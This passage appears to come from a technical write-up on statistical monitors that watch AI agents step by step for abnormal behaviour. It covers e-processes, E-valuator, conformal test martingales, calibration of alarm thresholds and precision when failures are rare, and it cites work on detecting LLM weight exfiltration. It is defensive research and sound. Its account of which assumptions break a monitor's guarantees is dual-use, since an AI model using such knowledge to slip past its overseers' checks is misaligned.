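The process behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets at fair odds that the agent's behaviour is abnormal. If the agent is normal, the gambler can't expect a profit and will rarely become rich. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the process ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. To keep the episode false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the process reaches 20.

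To prove the guarantee, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. Fair bets keep the average amount of money at or below 1, however the gambler decides when to stop. If more than one gambler in twenty reached 20, their money alone would raise the average above 1. The argument doesn't depend on the number of steps, so the guarantee holds for episodes of any length.

The likelihood ratio is a suitable factor because it averages 1 on normal steps. For independent, normally distributed scores and a target shift of 1 standard deviation, it is e^(x − 0.5). Here we apply it to the eight scores from the CUSUM example, where the onset is at step 4.

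| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Factor | 0.90 | 2.01 | 0.25 | 2.72 | 6.05 | 1.35 | 4.06 | 5.47 |
| E-process | 0.90 | 1.82 | 0.45 | 1.22 | 7.39 | 9.97 | **40.4** | 221 |

The e-process passes 20 at step 7, one step before the CUSUM alarm. This example favours the e-process because the onset comes early. The logarithm of the e-process is the CUSUM sum without its resets, so a long run of normal steps before the onset delays its alarm. If a shift of 1 begins after 50 normal steps, the e-process takes about 56 more steps to reach 20.

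The gambler can avoid this by dividing the initial stake among all possible onsets. In a 50-step episode, each starting step receives 1/50 of the stake, held until that step. The total is the Shiryaev–Roberts sum divided by 50, plus the stakes not yet in play. Evidence counted from the true onset must now reach up to 1,000 instead of 20. In CUSUM's units, that is a threshold of 6.9 instead of 5, which delays detection by up to about four steps for a shift of 1. The operator gets a guarantee for every episode of up to 50 steps, without relying on an approximate run-length formula.

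The guarantee still depends on the model of normal scores. Ville's inequality allows steps to depend on each other, but each step's factor must average at most 1 given all earlier steps. Suppose neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5 and a normal step happens to score 2. The next score then averages 1, and the factor e^(x − 0.5) multiplies a healthy agent's e-process by 2.4 on average, so the 5% limit no longer holds.

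*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) calibrates an e-process on normal data alone, but it scores whole responses. The method also assumes that, whatever the earlier responses were, each new one is no more likely to trigger the warning signs than responses were in calibration. Steps of one episode would often violate this assumption, because one odd step makes another more likely.

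### E-valuator and its need for labelled failures

Sadhuka and colleagues handle dependence by modelling the entire sequence of scores. After step t, their method, E-valuator, uses the ratio

M_t = p_fail(s_1, …, s_t) / p_success(s_1, …, s_t)

where each p is the probability density of the scores so far among failed or successful runs. If the densities are exact, M_t is an e-process under any dependence between steps. It also grows faster on failed runs than any other e-process, measured by the average of its logarithm.

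Nobody knows these densities, so E-valuator learns their ratio from labelled runs. For each step number, it trains a classifier that estimates the probability of success, g, from the scores so far. If a share π of all runs succeed, then by Bayes' rule

M_t = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

For example, if 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives a run a 20% chance of success after its fourth step, M_4 is 4 × 1.5 = 6. The labels describe whole runs, so nobody has to mark the step where a failure began. But the classifier needs labelled failures as well as successes, and a one-class monitor has no labelled failures.

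An estimated ratio is not an exact e-process, so a threshold of 1/α may produce more false alarms than permitted. E-valuator therefore uses e-process theory only for the statistic M_t. It sets the threshold from the highest M_t in each held-out successful run, as in the four-step procedure, and the guarantee comes from those runs. The table shows results on HotpotQA with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%.

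| Rule | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's estimated probability of success below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold from a randomised form of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Single threshold on verifier scores, set on whole runs | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator catches more than twice as many failures as the single threshold, but it also comes much closer to the permitted false-alarm rate. Tied scores may explain part of the difference. For tool-using agents, the verifier was a language model that wrote its probability as text, and such models tend to repeat round numbers. If many runs share the same lowest score, a small change in the threshold can switch between flagging all of them and flagging none. A permitted rate of 40% is far too high for an alarm that stops agents while they work.

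### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale is an e-process that doesn't need labelled failures or a model of the scores. Sadhuka and colleagues cite work by Vovk and colleagues that uses one to decide when to retrain a deployed model. The monitor ranks each new score among all the scores so far, breaking ties at random. The resulting p-value is close to 0 for an unusually high score and close to 1 for an unusually low one. If the scores are exchangeable (every ordering is equally likely), the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

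The monitor then bets that small p-values will be too common, multiplying the process at each step by a factor such as 0.5/√p, which averages 1 when p is evenly spread between 0 and 1. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the process by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. As before, with the alarm threshold at 20, a normal episode has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering an alarm.

The steps of an episode are not exchangeable, because normal scores can change with phase and prompt length, and neighbouring scores are often correlated. If an agent is behaving normally but its scores rise at every step because its context is growing, each new score is the highest so far. With the factor 0.5/√p, the process then typically passes 20 by about step 8. The alarm correctly indicates that the scores aren't exchangeable, but it has nothing to do with misbehaviour. When an agent does misbehave, its abnormal scores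 join the comparison set, so later abnormal scores look less unusual.

Whole episodes are much closer to exchangeable if the mix of tasks stays the same. An operator could rank each episode's highest value among those of earlier episodes and bet on the resulting p-values. Seven episodes in a row with p = 0.1 would raise the martingale to 24.7, although none of them would exceed a 5% threshold. The martingale can signal that normal behaviour has shifted and that the episode threshold may need recalibrating, but it can't interrupt an episode in time.

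### Single thresholds compared with E-valuator

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer and colleagues tested whether E-valuator's added complexity is worthwhile. They gave every monitor the same verifier scores and calibration data. Two monitors applied a single threshold to the raw score, one set by conformal risk control and the other by the high-confidence method. Two versions of E-valuator instead applied a threshold to the estimated ratio, one set by Ville's inequality and the other from held-out runs.

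In the first test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model worked through math problems step by step. Haiku got 90% right and the Mistral model got 26%. The other tests covered harmful replies in conversations and in single answers. None of the tests used activation distances.

The single thresholds were competitive. On the mathematics problems, the high-confidence threshold and the E-valuator with held-out calibration caught similar shares of wrong solutions. E-valuator caught the largest share of harmful conversations, while the single thresholds caught the largest share of harmful single answers. All methods kept their false-alarm rates within the limits except the version that relied on Ville's inequality, which exceeded them on Mistral's solutions at the 5% and 10% settings. The same weakness appeared on HotpotQA.

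The single thresholds also raised their alarms earlier, after about half the solution on the mathematics problems. But delay here is measured as the fraction of the sequence that the model had processed at the alarm, not the number of steps since the error began. If an error occurs at step 38 of 40 and the alarm follows at step 40, the delay is 1.0, the worst possible value, although the alarm came only two steps after the error. An alarm at step 4, before the error has occurred, gets a much better value of 0.1. The average delay also excludes errors that raised no alarm.

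Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite order in their own tests. On mathematics problems with a permitted false-alarm rate of 30%, E-valuator flagged failed runs after 5.5 steps on average, while every other method took at least 6.8. The two studies used different verifiers, problem-solving models and measures of delay, so it remains unclear which rule is faster. In practice, a one-class monitor that uses a simple rule with a well-calibrated episode threshold can come close to a method trained on labelled failures.

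The choice of score mattered more than the choice of rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the Mistral model's own token probabilities, detection at a 30% false-alarm setting fell from over 90% to about 50%, and all four monitors lost power. They also note that a single threshold doesn't account for systematic changes in scores between steps. An operator can correct for these changes before calibration by using separate baselines for each phase or prompt length.

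### Precision when failures are rare

A guaranteed false-alarm rate doesn't show how many alarms are real. That share is the precision, and it depends on how often the agent fails. If a share π of episodes fail, then

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + R × (1 − π))

where recall is the share of failures caught and R is the episode false-alarm rate. By this formula, Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector, with 63% recall and 10% false alarms, has a precision of 0.25 when 5% of runs fail and 0.06 when 1% do. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 5% reduces recall only to 58% and raises precision to 0.38 and 0.10. These figures are calculated, since 144 of the 165 runs in the test set were failures and nearly every alarm there was correct.

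These figures may be optimistic. The detector's AUROC falls from 0.859 to 0.813 when each successful run is left out of its own reference, so recall on new runs may be lower than 63%. The threshold also comes from only 21 successful runs. If an operator used the second highest of 21 values as the threshold, the true false-alarm rate would average 9% over possible reference sets but exceed 21% for one set in twenty.

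For an operator with 1,000 runs a day and a 1% failure rate, the 5% setting produces about 55 alarms a day, six of them for actual failures. Naagarajan and Streif recommend setting the threshold by how many alarms the reviewers can handle. Automatic intervention can do harm even when the score is good. Gao cites work on a critic model with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions could lower an agent's success rate.

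An alarm multiplies the odds that an episode has failed by the detector's recall divided by its false-alarm rate. For the combined detector, this factor is 6.3 at the 10% setting and 11.5 at the 5% setting. If 1% of episodes fail, the factor must be 99 for half of all alarms to be real. A monitor that catches half the failures would need an episode false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, and certifying that rate with 95% confidence takes 598 independent normal episodes.
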